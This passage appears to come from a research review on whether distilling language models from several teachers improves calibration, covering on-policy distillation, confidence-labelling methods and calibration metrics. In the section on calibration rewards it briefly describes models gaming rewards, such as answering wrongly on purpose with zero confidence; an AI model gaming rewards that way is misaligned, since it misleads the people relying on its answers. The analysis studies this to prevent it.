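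A few teachers give only a rough estimate of the split. If 70% of all possible teachers would say 1912, the share in a random sample of three has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. This falls to 14 points with ten teachers and 6 with 50. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) examined the same problem with people's labels for pairs of sentences. A few annotators per item were enough for a student to match the overall distribution of labels, but ranking the items by how uncertain people were took many more. No amount of label smoothing recovered that ranking.

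The choice of teacher also has to be random. If history questions always go to one teacher and engineering questions to another, the mixture for any given question contains only one teacher.

**The majority's answer.** In the bridge example, a student trained on the majority's answer is right more often, but it doesn't learn how the teachers were split. Cui and Pei's experiments with simple classifiers suggest how much uncertainty this can remove. They trained students only on a teacher's top label. On Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from map data, a student was as accurate as its teacher (both about 72%) but had about half the entropy (0.41 compared with 0.80). On images of handwritten digits, the entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.09.

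The fall in average entropy on Covertype is real, because with 10,000 test examples the average is accurate to within about 0.01. Cui and Pei regard the differences in entropy as insignificant because the ranges of one standard deviation around the two means overlap, but those standard deviations describe how much individual examples vary. On three smaller datasets, however, the entropy of the same kind of student changed little, and a neural network student on the digits had slightly more entropy than its teacher.

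**Training on a report of the disagreement** is the only recipe that teaches the student to state the disagreement within a single answer. Someone first has to group the teachers' answers by meaning and write the report, for example "Most accounts give 1912, but some give 1915". On a new question, the student has to predict whether the teachers would disagree and what the rival answer would be. The training set also needs plain answers to questions on which the teachers agreed, or the student may learn to invent a rival answer for every question.

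### One small teacher, sampled several times

Cui and Pei also compared training a language model on one answer per question with training it on several. The teacher was GPT-2, a small early model, which they fine-tuned on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with expert answers. The students were copies of DistilGPT2, which is even smaller.

They measured how much each model's answers vary, which they call its noise. For each question they drew ten answers from a model, converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between pairs. They then fitted a straight line across questions to predict the student's noise from the teacher's. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in the student's noise that this line explains.

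| The student's training answers | R² | Mean noise | Similarity to experts' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from the teacher | 0.071 | 0.678 | 0.319 |
| Three from the teacher | 0.109 | 0.663 | 0.346 |
| Five from the teacher | 0.138 | 0.657 | 0.353 |
| The experts' answers, with no teacher | 0.151 | 0.505 | – |

Training on five answers per question instead of one nearly doubled the R², as the mixture result suggested it might. But a student that never saw the teacher's answers had a higher R² than any of these students. Some questions probably invite more varied answers than others, whichever texts a model learns from, and much of the R² may reflect that. The R² also varied with the teacher's sampling temperature. With one answer per question, it was 0.095 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.056 at 2.0. The one-answer row matches the result at 1.2, so lowering the temperature from 1.2 to 0.5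 alone achieved more than half of the gain from using three answers.

Five samples from one small model also can't stand in for five different teachers, because they all share that model's mistakes. The noise measure doesn't measure calibration, because it never compares the spread of the answers with how often they are right. It might rate "The bridge opened in 1912" as closer to "The bridge opened in 1915" than to a differently worded answer that gives the same date.

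Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether distillation narrows the spread of a student's answers. In one, Cui and Pei drew 1,000 answers from each model and found the students' distributions noticeably narrower than the teacher's. In another, 20 students learned from the same teacher answers, and their answers varied slightly more than the teacher's.

Cui and Pei prove that students trained on one sampled answer per question have, on average, no more entropy than the teacher, provided that the students' pooled answers have no more entropy than the teacher's. Using the variance of the answers' meanings as a stand-in for entropy, they found that this condition held for more than 99.9% of questions. They explain that the theorem does not cover the second experiment, where every student learned from the same teacher answers. But each student in both experiments learned from one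 fixed answer per question, so this explains why the theorem does not apply, but not why one experiment produced narrower students and the other wider ones. The mixture result does not predict narrowing either, since single samples have the right optimum on average, so something else has to cause it, such as memorisation.

Translation offers some further support for using several answers. *Don't Throw Away Data* (2024) trained students on several of a teacher's translations of each sentence. The students captured the teacher's distribution better and translated better, though they again learned from one teacher at a time.

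### Many specialists, one teacher per question

In 2026, several developers adopted a method whose name suggests exactly the kind of training at issue here. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and teachers score them token by token. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) presented it as a new way to finish training a model, and Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the steps:

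1. Fine-tune a model on a broad set of answers.
2. Train separate copies of it by reinforcement learning, each on one domain, such as mathematics or software engineering. These copies are the teachers.
3. Have the student, which starts as another copy of the model from the first step, answer questions from all the domains.
4. Send each answer to the teacher for its domain, and move the student's token probabilities towards that teacher's.

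Each question therefore has only one teacher. The mathematics and software teachers might disagree about when a bridge opened, but the student cannot learn this because only one of them scores its answer. The student can pick up that teacher's uncertainty, but also its overconfidence.

*MOPD-Router* (2026) describes one teacher per prompt as the typical protocol. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sending each prompt to exactly one of twelve specialists, and in *Micius-Flash* (2026) each answer goes to one of four.

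*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is less clear. Its formula adds up weighted reverse KL divergences from all of the more than ten teachers. Taken literally, this would train the student towards the teachers' logarithmic pool on every question. But according to the accompanying text, the student learns from the expert relevant to the task. The developers also sorted the training samples by teacher, so that the hardware held at most one teacher's output layer at a time. This suggests that each sample had only one teacher.

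If several teachers did score the same answer in this way, blends could become more common. Suppose one teacher gives Lyon and 1912 a probability of 0.9 each, and the other gives Lille and 1915 a probability of 0.9 each. Both give the remaining 0.1 to the rival city or year, and both judge the city and the year separately. Each teacher then writes a blend 18% of the time, so 18% of the answers in a mixture of their written answers are blends. Their logarithmic pool gives all four combinations of city and year the same probability, so 50% of its answers are blends.

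A few methods do let several teachers influence one answer, though not in ways that clearly preserve their disagreement:

- *Distill What You Trust* (2026) has several teachers score the same text and weights them by their estimated reliability. What it calls calibration puts the teachers' scores on a common scale and does not concern whether confidence matches accuracy.
- *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (2026) combines all the teachers that pass a check of the answer. Teachers that pass the same check will generally agree on the final answer, so the student sees little disagreement about it.
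- *MOPD-Router* chooses teachers token by token. One teacher could thus guide the city and another the year, which would help if each were the better judge of its part and would otherwise produce a blend.

Evaluations of these methods mainly measure ability. Ma and colleagues' student recovered 94% of the specialists' average improvement over the starting model, compared with 88% for the best alternative, but they did not report its calibration. They also found that training was stable only when the teachers came from the same starting model as the student. This is a serious limitation for calibration because teachers with a common origin are likely to share more errors than teachers from different developers.

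Having more specialists does not guarantee better answers. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) tested the ordinary method on Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, and the student did no better than one taught by the best specialist alone. Feedback on following instructions varied several times as much as feedback on mathematics, and it dominated the student's training. Most of the improvement over the ordinary method came from reducing the influence of that feedback.

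### Two teachers and the decision to call a tool

Even if each question has only one teacher, what the student learns from that teacher can affect its answers to another teacher's questions. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) studied this in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, using a model that must decide whether to answer directly or call a tool (an outside program). They trained a 9-billion-parameter student with two teachers from the same base model. One teacher specialised in tool calls and the other in direct answers, and each scored only the student's answers to its own kind of prompt.

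The student called a tool on 91.5% of the prompts that needed one, compared with 75.5% for a model fine-tuned on both kinds of written answer. But it also called a tool on 14.2% of the prompts that needed a direct answer, compared with 4.9%.

Shen and colleagues traced part of the problem to a step meant to save computation. Each teacher returned probabilities for only its 32 most probable tokens at each position, and the loss ignored the rest. On prompts that needed a direct answer, those 32 tokens held 99.99% of the teacher's probability, but the token that opens a tool call was among them on only 0.4% of the prompts. If the student gave that token too much probability, the loss usually didn't correct it. The tool teacher ranked the token first on all of its own prompts.

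Adding the missing token back at every position cut unnecessary tool calls from 14.2% to 3.7%. Adding a different token of similar probability left them at 13.3%, so the effect depended on which token was added, not just on the length of the list. Restoring the missing token only at the first position had little effect, because the student wrote ordinary text before calling the tool.

The full correction also cut necessary calls by 12.4 percentage points, to 79.1%. It mostly made the student less likely to call a tool, whether or not the prompt needed one. The AUROC for separating prompts that need a tool from those that don't, based on the student's first token, rose only from 0.969 to 0.973. Adding the student's own 32 most probable tokens to the list was a better compromise, with 7.4% unnecessary calls, 87.0% of the necessary ones and an AUROC of 0.976.

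A shortened list can therefore contain nearly all of a teacher's probability and still leave out the correction that a student needs. The loss in *Micius-Flash* also uses 32 tokens, and it groups all the others into one category. This should prevent the particular failure that Shen and colleagues found, because the loss penalizes a student that puts 10% of its probability outside the list when the teacher puts 0.01% there.

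One teacher nearly always called a tool and the other nearly always answered directly, because their developers had trained them to. Their disagreement therefore did not reflect doubt about any prompt, and a student that averaged them would have learned nothing about which prompts were hard to classify.

### Direct measurements of calibration

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the central question directly, which would mean comparing the calibration of a student fine-tuned on the written answers of several language models with that of a student fine-tuned on the answers of just one. Fang and colleagues, who developed the method that keeps different teachers separate, note that most work on several teachers aims at accuracy and often overlooks uncertainty.

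Several studies include parts of the experiment needed to answer this question. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning on text alone with fine-tuning that also used a larger teacher's token probabilities. On short summaries of news articles, adding these probabilities raised a factual consistency score from 73.8% to 76.2% in Llama 2 and from 76.0% to 77.6% in Qwen 2.5. Nguyen, He and colleagues argue that hard targets cause overconfidence, but these tests measured whether the summaries were faithful to the articles, not whether the models' confidence was justified. The table compares this study with the others.

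| Study | Several different teachers | Student writes free text | Calibration measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Pei | No, one teacher sampled repeatedly | Yes | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes, but one per question | Yes | No |
| Nemani and colleagues | No, versions of one model | No, it classifies texts | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | No, the model's own samples | Yes | Yes |
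| Fang and colleagues | Yes | No, it classifies proteins and images | Only in simulations |

A test of several teachers also needs a comparison student trained on one teacher's answers. Zhao and colleagues report that the answers a model reaches through repeated reasoning already form a well-calibrated distribution. If so, sampling one teacher many times might provide much of the benefit that a developer hopes to get from several. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) likewise estimates confidence from 100 samples per question without needing different teachers.

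Comparing a student before and after fine-tuning would not answer the question either, because instruction tuning often harms calibration by itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found this effect in every chat format tested. A student trained on several teachers' answers could therefore end up worse calibrated than it was before fine-tuning, but still better calibrated than a student trained on one teacher's answers.

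A direct test could measure confidence by repeated sampling. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this for written answers to mathematics problems. It samples eight answers, groups the equivalent ones, and takes the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Choosing the largest group biases the estimate upwards, especially with as few as eight answers. If a student model is equally likely to give either of two dates, the largest group will contain 64% of eight answers on average, so the student would look overconfident even if each date were right half the time. With 100 answers, the average falls to 54%.

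## Teaching a model to state its own confidence

A developer can train a model to end each answer with a confidence level, such as "Confidence: 70%", so that a user can ask once and still learn how reliable the answer is. Each training answer then needs a confidence label, and a developer with several teachers has to decide whose uncertainty to base it on.

### Three targets for one number

The label could be how often the teachers agree, how often the teachers are right, or how often the student is right, and these can differ widely. Suppose nine of ten teachers give 1912 as the year a bridge opened, and that when nine of ten agree on a date, they are right 80% of the time. The student has learned only some of the teachers' answers, so on questions like this it gives the majority's answer half the time, whether or not that answer is right. Its other answers are always wrong. It is therefore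 right 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time.

| What the label measures | Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the teachers agree | 90% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| How often the teachers' majority is right | 80% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| How often the student is right | 40% | 0 | 0.24 |

A user deciding whether to trust the student's answer needs the 40%. The 90% is an accurate confidence for a different claim, that most teachers say 1912. If the student writes "1921, confidence 90%", the teachers' agreement is evidence against its answer.

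A student that could tell when it had given the majority's answer would do better than one that states 40% for every answer. It would state 80% for the majority's answer and 0% for the rest, which would lower its expected Brier score to 0.08. A student that states its success rate on a question is calibrated, but its confidence does not separate the right answers to that question from the wrong ones.

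Without special training, models often state too much confidence. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) found that GPT-4o correctly answered 35% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, with an ECE of 0.45. When it chose from four options, its accuracy rose to 73% and its ECE fell to 0.04. Considering rival answers reduces overconfidence in people and may have helped GPT-4o too, but the options always included the right answer, which made the questions easier.

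Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that on a set of chemistry questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 72% of the time but stated an average confidence of 99.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 84% of the time and stated an average confidence of 84%, while GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. The paper describes a "scaling law of miscalibration", in which more capable models remain overconfident, but its figures include exceptions.

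### A teacher that can see the solution

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this overconfidence to on-policy distillation. The methods they studied use the same model as student and teacher. The student is given only the question, while the teacher is also given privileged information, which will not be available when people use the model. This information is a worked demonstration in self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), and can be one of the model's own successful attempts in self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The student generates an answer and a confidence, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

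Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The teacher's extra information helps to show whether an answer is right, and the student never sees it.
2. This information makes the teacher more certain of what to write.
3. Developers choose information that helps, so the teacher is right more often than the student.
4. Training moves the student's stated confidence towards the teacher's.
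5. The student therefore becomes more confident than its own success rate justifies.

The first premise is sound, because a student that sees only the question cannot reproduce a confidence that depends on the solution. At best it learns an average. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best average is the student's own success rate, which would be perfectly calibrated. But the proof assumes that the student's and the teacher's answers are equally likely to be right on average, which is false once developers choose helpful information. If the teacher is right 90% of the time and the student 40%, a student that learned the teacher's average success rate would state 90% confidence.

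The difference can be large. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on partial solutions from failed attempts. The model went on to reach a correct answer 77% of the time when it could see the reference solution, compared with 37% when it couldn't.

The second premise is true of the teacher, because extra information lowers the average entropy of its answers. If X is the question, Z the extra information and A the answer,

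H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X),

where the last term is the information that Z adds about A. But a student of very certain teachers need not become very certain itself. If it cannot tell apart questions to which the teacher gives different answers, training moves it towards a pool of those answers, as it does when several teachers disagree. Zhang and colleagues used the reverse KL divergence, which leads to a logarithmic pool. This can exaggerate a majority but does not create certainty from an even split. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* even predicts that distillation with the forward divergence can make a student less certain where the teacher's extra information matters most.

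In the experiments, the demonstration in the SDFT teacher's prompt ended with "Confidence: 1.0". This complicates the fourth premise, because the teacher may simply have copied that number. Showing the teacher the same demonstration without the number would separate the effect of copying from the effect of knowing the solution.

On the chemistry questions, SDFT raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 31.0% to 49.1% and its mean confidence from 89.7% to 97.2%. Because accuracy rose more than confidence, the overconfidence gap narrowed from 58.7 to 48.1 percentage points. The gap narrowed in all eight comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, which covered two models, two tasks, and both SDFT and SDPO. They nevertheless conclude that distillation made overconfidence worse.

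The damage was sometimes clearer in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. When Qwen3-8B learned through SDFT to call software tools, this chance fell from 0.40 to 0.09 because the model gave almost every answer a confidence near 1. The measure fell in two of the four SDFT comparisons and rose in the other two.

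On-policy distillation can also reduce overconfidence. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* changed the loss so that the teacher could correct tokens the student was already confident about. On a set of mathematics problems, the resulting student had higher accuracy and lower ECE than one trained by ordinary on-policy distillation.

### Replacing the confidence with a measured success rate

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but replaces the confidence label:

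1. The student attempts each training question several times, usually eight.
2. A program checks the attempts. If three of the eight are right, the label is 0.375.
3. The developer writes this number over the confidence in the student's answer, and over the one in the teacher's prompt.
4. Distillation then proceeds as before.

The model states its confidence after the answer, so changing the confidence barely affects how the model learns the answer. The table shows the results of adding the method to SDFT. Gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap means underconfidence.

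| Model and task | Gap before training | Gap, SDFT | Gap, CaOPD | ECE, SDFT | ECE, CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 58.7 | 48.1 | −11.8 | 0.486 | 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 32.4 | 32.0 | −0.7 | 0.321 | 0.228 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | 49.3 | 43.0 | 8.1 | 0.429 | 0.176 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 36.7 | 30.5 | 17.0 | 0.304 | 0.177 |

ECE fell every time, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose by up to 4.5 points. The gap of −0.7 is close to zero only because large errors in both directions cancelled, and ECE, which doesn't let them cancel in this way, was 0.228.

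On chemistry, Qwen3-8B became underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.382 and an accuracy of 50.0%. This is possibly because the training attempts used a sampling temperature of 1.0 and the evaluation used 0.6, and the model may be right more often at the lower temperature. Olmo became even more underconfident when it learned chemistry first and tool use second. It got 67.6% of the tool tasks right but stated a mean confidence of 0.427. Its Brier score was 0.331, worse than the 0.294 with SDFT alone.

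The training also did not always carry over to new tasks. After CaOPD training on chemistry alone, Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 95.4% on tool use, where it was right 64.7% of the time. Before any training, its average stated confidence was 97.1% and its accuracy was the same. For transfer from tool use to chemistry, CaOPD had a much lower ECE than SDFT (0.358 against 0.599).

The number of attempts matters because a language model learns how often each label appears, not the average of the labels. Suppose the student is right 70% of the time and each label comes from one separate attempt. Each label is then either 100% or 0%, so an ideal student would state 100% for 70% of its answers and 0% for the rest, regardless of which were right. Its mean confidence would be correct, but its expected Brier score would be 0.42, twice the 0.21 of a student that always stated 70%. The reverse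 divergence could also exaggerate the more common label, which may be why Zhang and colleagues found that labels from four or fewer attempts left their model overconfident.

### When the teachers are different models

In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the teacher is the same model as the student, with extra information in its prompt. Their argument applies only partly when the teachers are several different models. A teacher with more knowledge than the student still resembles one that has seen the solution. If the teacher writes "Confidence: 95%" because it can recall a date, the student may learn to write the same about dates that the student can't recall.

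But teachers without the solution are sometimes unsure and sometimes contradict one another. A student that learns the mixture of their answers can then be less certain than any of them. The argument therefore applies best to questions on which the teachers agree and the student does not know the answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test different models as teachers, so the size of the effect in that case is unknown.

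Their remedy extends more easily, because a developer can measure the student's success rate whoever the teachers are. It also stops the teachers' disagreement from affecting the confidence label. Several teachers could still improve the student's calibration, but only indirectly, for example by giving it better answers or helping it recognise hard questions.

### Training on labels

Researchers began training models to state their confidence before on-policy distillation became common. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state the probability that its answer was right, using measured accuracy as the label, according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives "61%" as an example of the model's stated confidence.

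Linguistic calibration applies the same idea to words. Mielke and colleagues (2022) used a separate probe to estimate the chance that an answer was right, and trained a model to match its wording to the estimate. A low estimate might lead to "I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure". Words are easier to read than numbers, but someone has to decide what probability a word like "probably" conveys. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) left that decision to a simulated listener, and trained a model so that the listener would accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones.

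*ConfTuner* (2025) changes the loss so that a model can learn an intermediate confidence from answers marked only right or wrong. If r_c is the probability that the model states confidence c, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

Σ r_c (c − y)².

For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the expected loss is lowest when the model always states 70%. Ordinary training on labels of 0% and 100% would instead lead the model to state 0% sometimes and 100% at other times.

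A student does not always learn the most accurate label best. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict, from a model's internal state just before it answered, whether the answer would be right. On four sets of factual questions, the probe's ECE for Qwen3-14B was between 0.014 and 0.078, while the model's stated confidence had an ECE between 0.178 and 0.661.

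They then replaced the confidences in the model's own answers with the probe's estimates and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the result. In one training example, the model had wrongly named York as the first British city to be European City of Culture, with 85% confidence, and the probe lowered this to 66%. The training reduced the ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on questions like those used in training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other sets. Replacing each estimate with the average across all 20 attempts at the same question lowered the ECE on the other sets further, to 0.099.

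Labels based on the model's measured success rate were more accurate than the probe's but produced a worse-calibrated student. Xi and colleagues suggest that the internal state does not reflect everything that affects the success rate, so the student can only memorise the rest. If so, the agreement of other models may be even harder to learn, since it also depends on what those models know.

The probe mainly showed which questions the model could answer. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65. In the bridge example, it would therefore probably be easier for a student to learn to state a confidence of about 40% than to learn which of its answers should get 80%.

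### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to a reward for each answer. Models that learn to reason usually receive 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer. Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty. If q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

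R = y − (q − y)².

A right answer with confidence 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. If an answer is right with probability p, stating confidence p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so a model can't raise its expected reward by sacrificing accuracy for calibration.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Using log loss instead could encourage the same behavior, even alongside a reward for right answers. If a model's answer has a 40% chance of being right and it states 40% confidence, its expected reward is 0.4 minus an expected log loss of 0.67, or −0.27. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

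Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs. The "other tasks" in the table are six sets of questions that the model did not train on.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
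| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on HotpotQA and by 0.2 points in a similar experiment on mathematics. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, and without that step its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

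Accuracy fell more when the model first learned from another model's writing. Before training one version on mathematics, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, had written the analyses of uncertainty. This version had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.18 on other tasks compared with 0.25 for plain RLCR, but its accuracy on those tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9%. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of its other abilities.

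Zhang and colleagues report a larger drop in accuracy from RLCR itself. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chemistry from 74.5% to 65.8%, and it lowered accuracy by between 3.8 and 7.8 points in their three other comparisons. CaOPD reached 80.3% on the same chemistry questions when they added it to SDPO, but SDPO alone had reached 80.6%, so CaOPD's higher accuracy than RLCR came from the distillation method. The two were about equally well calibrated on chemistry, with ECEs of 0.143 for RLCR and 0.141 for CaOPD, but CaOPD was better calibrated on tool use.

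The two groups used different models and tasks, which may explain the disagreement. The reward may be another reason. Because the expected reward is p², raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward. RLCR could therefore give a model less incentive to improve on hard questions, although many training algorithms rescale rewards, which may offset this. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also reports that models exploited combined rewards for correctness and confidence on practical datasets. Damani and colleagues proved which behaviour earns the highest reward, but not that training will produce it.

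Reinforcement learning also has trouble teaching a model to state confidence levels that it rarely tries, because training can reward a number only when the model states it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The AUROC of Damani and colleagues' model did improve on HotpotQA, from 0.54 to 0.69, so the problem may depend on the starting model.

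Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and label each answer with the average of the question's success rate and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40% of the answers are right, the right ones get 0.7 and the wrong ones get 0.2, and the mean label is still 0.4. They balance the training set so that every label is equally common, and they train the model's reasoning only on right answers. Across 16 sets of questions and five reinforcement learning methods, the added stage improved both calibration and discrimination without a notable loss of accuracy.

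### Agreement as a confidence label

Measuring success rates requires known answers. Agreement among teachers is an attractive substitute because it doesn't require them. As of early December 2026, however, no published method appears to train a student to state the level of agreement among several different models as its own confidence.

The closest methods train on questions with known answers and use agreement between models as evidence that an answer is right. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) gave the answers of five or seven language models to a small additional model, which learned to predict whether each answer was right. Its predictions were often better calibrated than the models' own probabilities or stated confidences. But the version that saw only one model's answers, trained with a loss that emphasises difficult cases, did best overall.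 The method in *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) also learns to convert patterns of agreement into probabilities of being right. Both methods need answers from the other models for each new question, whereas a student that stated its own confidence would not.

The student's agreement with the teachers may be a better confidence label than the teachers' agreement with one another. In the bridge example, the student gives the majority's answer half the time, so its label would be 50%. This is much closer to its 40% success rate than the teachers' 90% agreement is. Multiplying the 50% by the majority's 80% accuracy gives exactly 40%.

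Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this with one teacher, using the share of the student's attempts that matched the teacher's answer. The ECE was only slightly higher than with checked answers (0.271 versus 0.266 on chemistry, and 0.240 versus 0.228 on tool use). But that teacher had seen a correct demonstration, so matching its answer was almost the same as being right. Ordinary teachers, which haven't seen one, would be a less reliable standard.

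Any label based on agreement fails when the teachers share an error, as language models often do. If all ten teachers give the same wrong date and the student learns it, the student agrees with them every time, so the label is 100% on a question the student always gets wrong.

Even when a single model repeatedly gives the same answer, that answer can often be wrong. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) examined 9,218 mathematics problems on which Qwen3-4B gave varying answers. On 28% of them, no answer appeared in at least half of the eight attempts. On the rest, the most common answer was right only 69% of the time, compared with 87% when the same threshold was applied to the full set of 29,434 problems. Agreement was therefore less reliable on the problems from which the model had most to learn.

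Some methods nevertheless use agreement to create the teacher's privileged information. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher is a frozen copy of the model that receives the consensus of the model's own attempts as a reference solution. If the consensus is wrong, the teacher guides the student towards the error. Zhang and colleagues' argument suggests that the student may also learn to be too certain of it.

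In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) studied GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. The model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on about three-quarters of the questions, and those answers were wrong 48% of the time. Ding also compared different companies' models on 46 of the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of these, about twice as often as expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models failed the same six questions. The sample is small, and a few of the official answers may themselves be wrong.

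Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions. A developer could reduce this false agreement by showing each teacher the options in a different order. The developer could also correct the labels using questions with known answers, which show how often the teachers are right at each level of agreement. But a correction based only on agreement gives the same label to two kinds of question on which nine of ten teachers agree, even if those teachers are right on 95% of one kind and 50% of the other.

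## How to test whether several teachers made a model's uncertainty more honest

A student trained by several teachers can have a lower ECE than a student trained by one and still be no better at identifying which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose three students answer the same 1,000 questions. Each gets 90% of the first 500 right and 50% of the other 500, or 70% overall. They differ only in their confidence.

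| The student's confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Strict pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% or 50%, as appropriate | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 90% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

ECE exposes the student whose confidence is always 90%, but it is zero for the other two students, even though only one of them has confidence scores that help a user decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports AUROC alongside ECE for this reason. Temperature scaling does not improve how answers are ranked by confidence. A temperature of about 2.6 turns every 90% into 70%, which calibrates the overconfident student but leaves its AUROC at 0.50.

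*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures the information that a constant forecast misses. A forecaster that gives the overall rate for every question is calibrated, but its average KL divergence from the true probabilities equals the information the questions carry about the outcome, which is about 0.10 for the student that always predicts 70%.

The Brier score separates the two calibrated students, but it can't show why one score is lower. A student that is right 78% of the time and always gives 78% confidence also scores 0.17. A student that learned more right answers from several teachers would get a better Brier score even if it learned nothing from their disagreement.

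### Ranking, ties and bins

AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one. The student whose confidence is either 90% or 50% gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, which make 210,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 112,500 pairs, the wrong answer does in 12,500, and the two tie in 85,000. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 155,000/210,000, or 0.74.

Strict pairwise ranking, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used for stated confidence, gives no credit for ties:

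P(c₊ > c₋) = AUROC − ½ P(c₊ = c₋).

Here c₊ and c₋ are the confidences of a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. Because the formula gives ties no credit, a student that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0 instead of 0.50. The AUROC formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) also gives ties no credit, so figures labelled "AUROC" in different papers may not be comparable.

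Strict pairwise ranking also has a weakness, because meaningless variation in confidence raises the score. Adding a tiny random number to each confidence of the student that always assigns 70% would raise its score from 0 to 0.50. The student that assigns either 90% or 50% would then look only slightly better, at 0.54. A researcher should report both measures, since a large difference between them shows that a student uses few levels of confidence.

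Ties are common when models state their confidence as a number. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values on a set of film reviews and chose 95% for more than half of them. Rejecting the least confident 24% of answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%. Reaching 98% would have required rejecting 40% of answers, because no threshold would reject a share between 24% and 40%.

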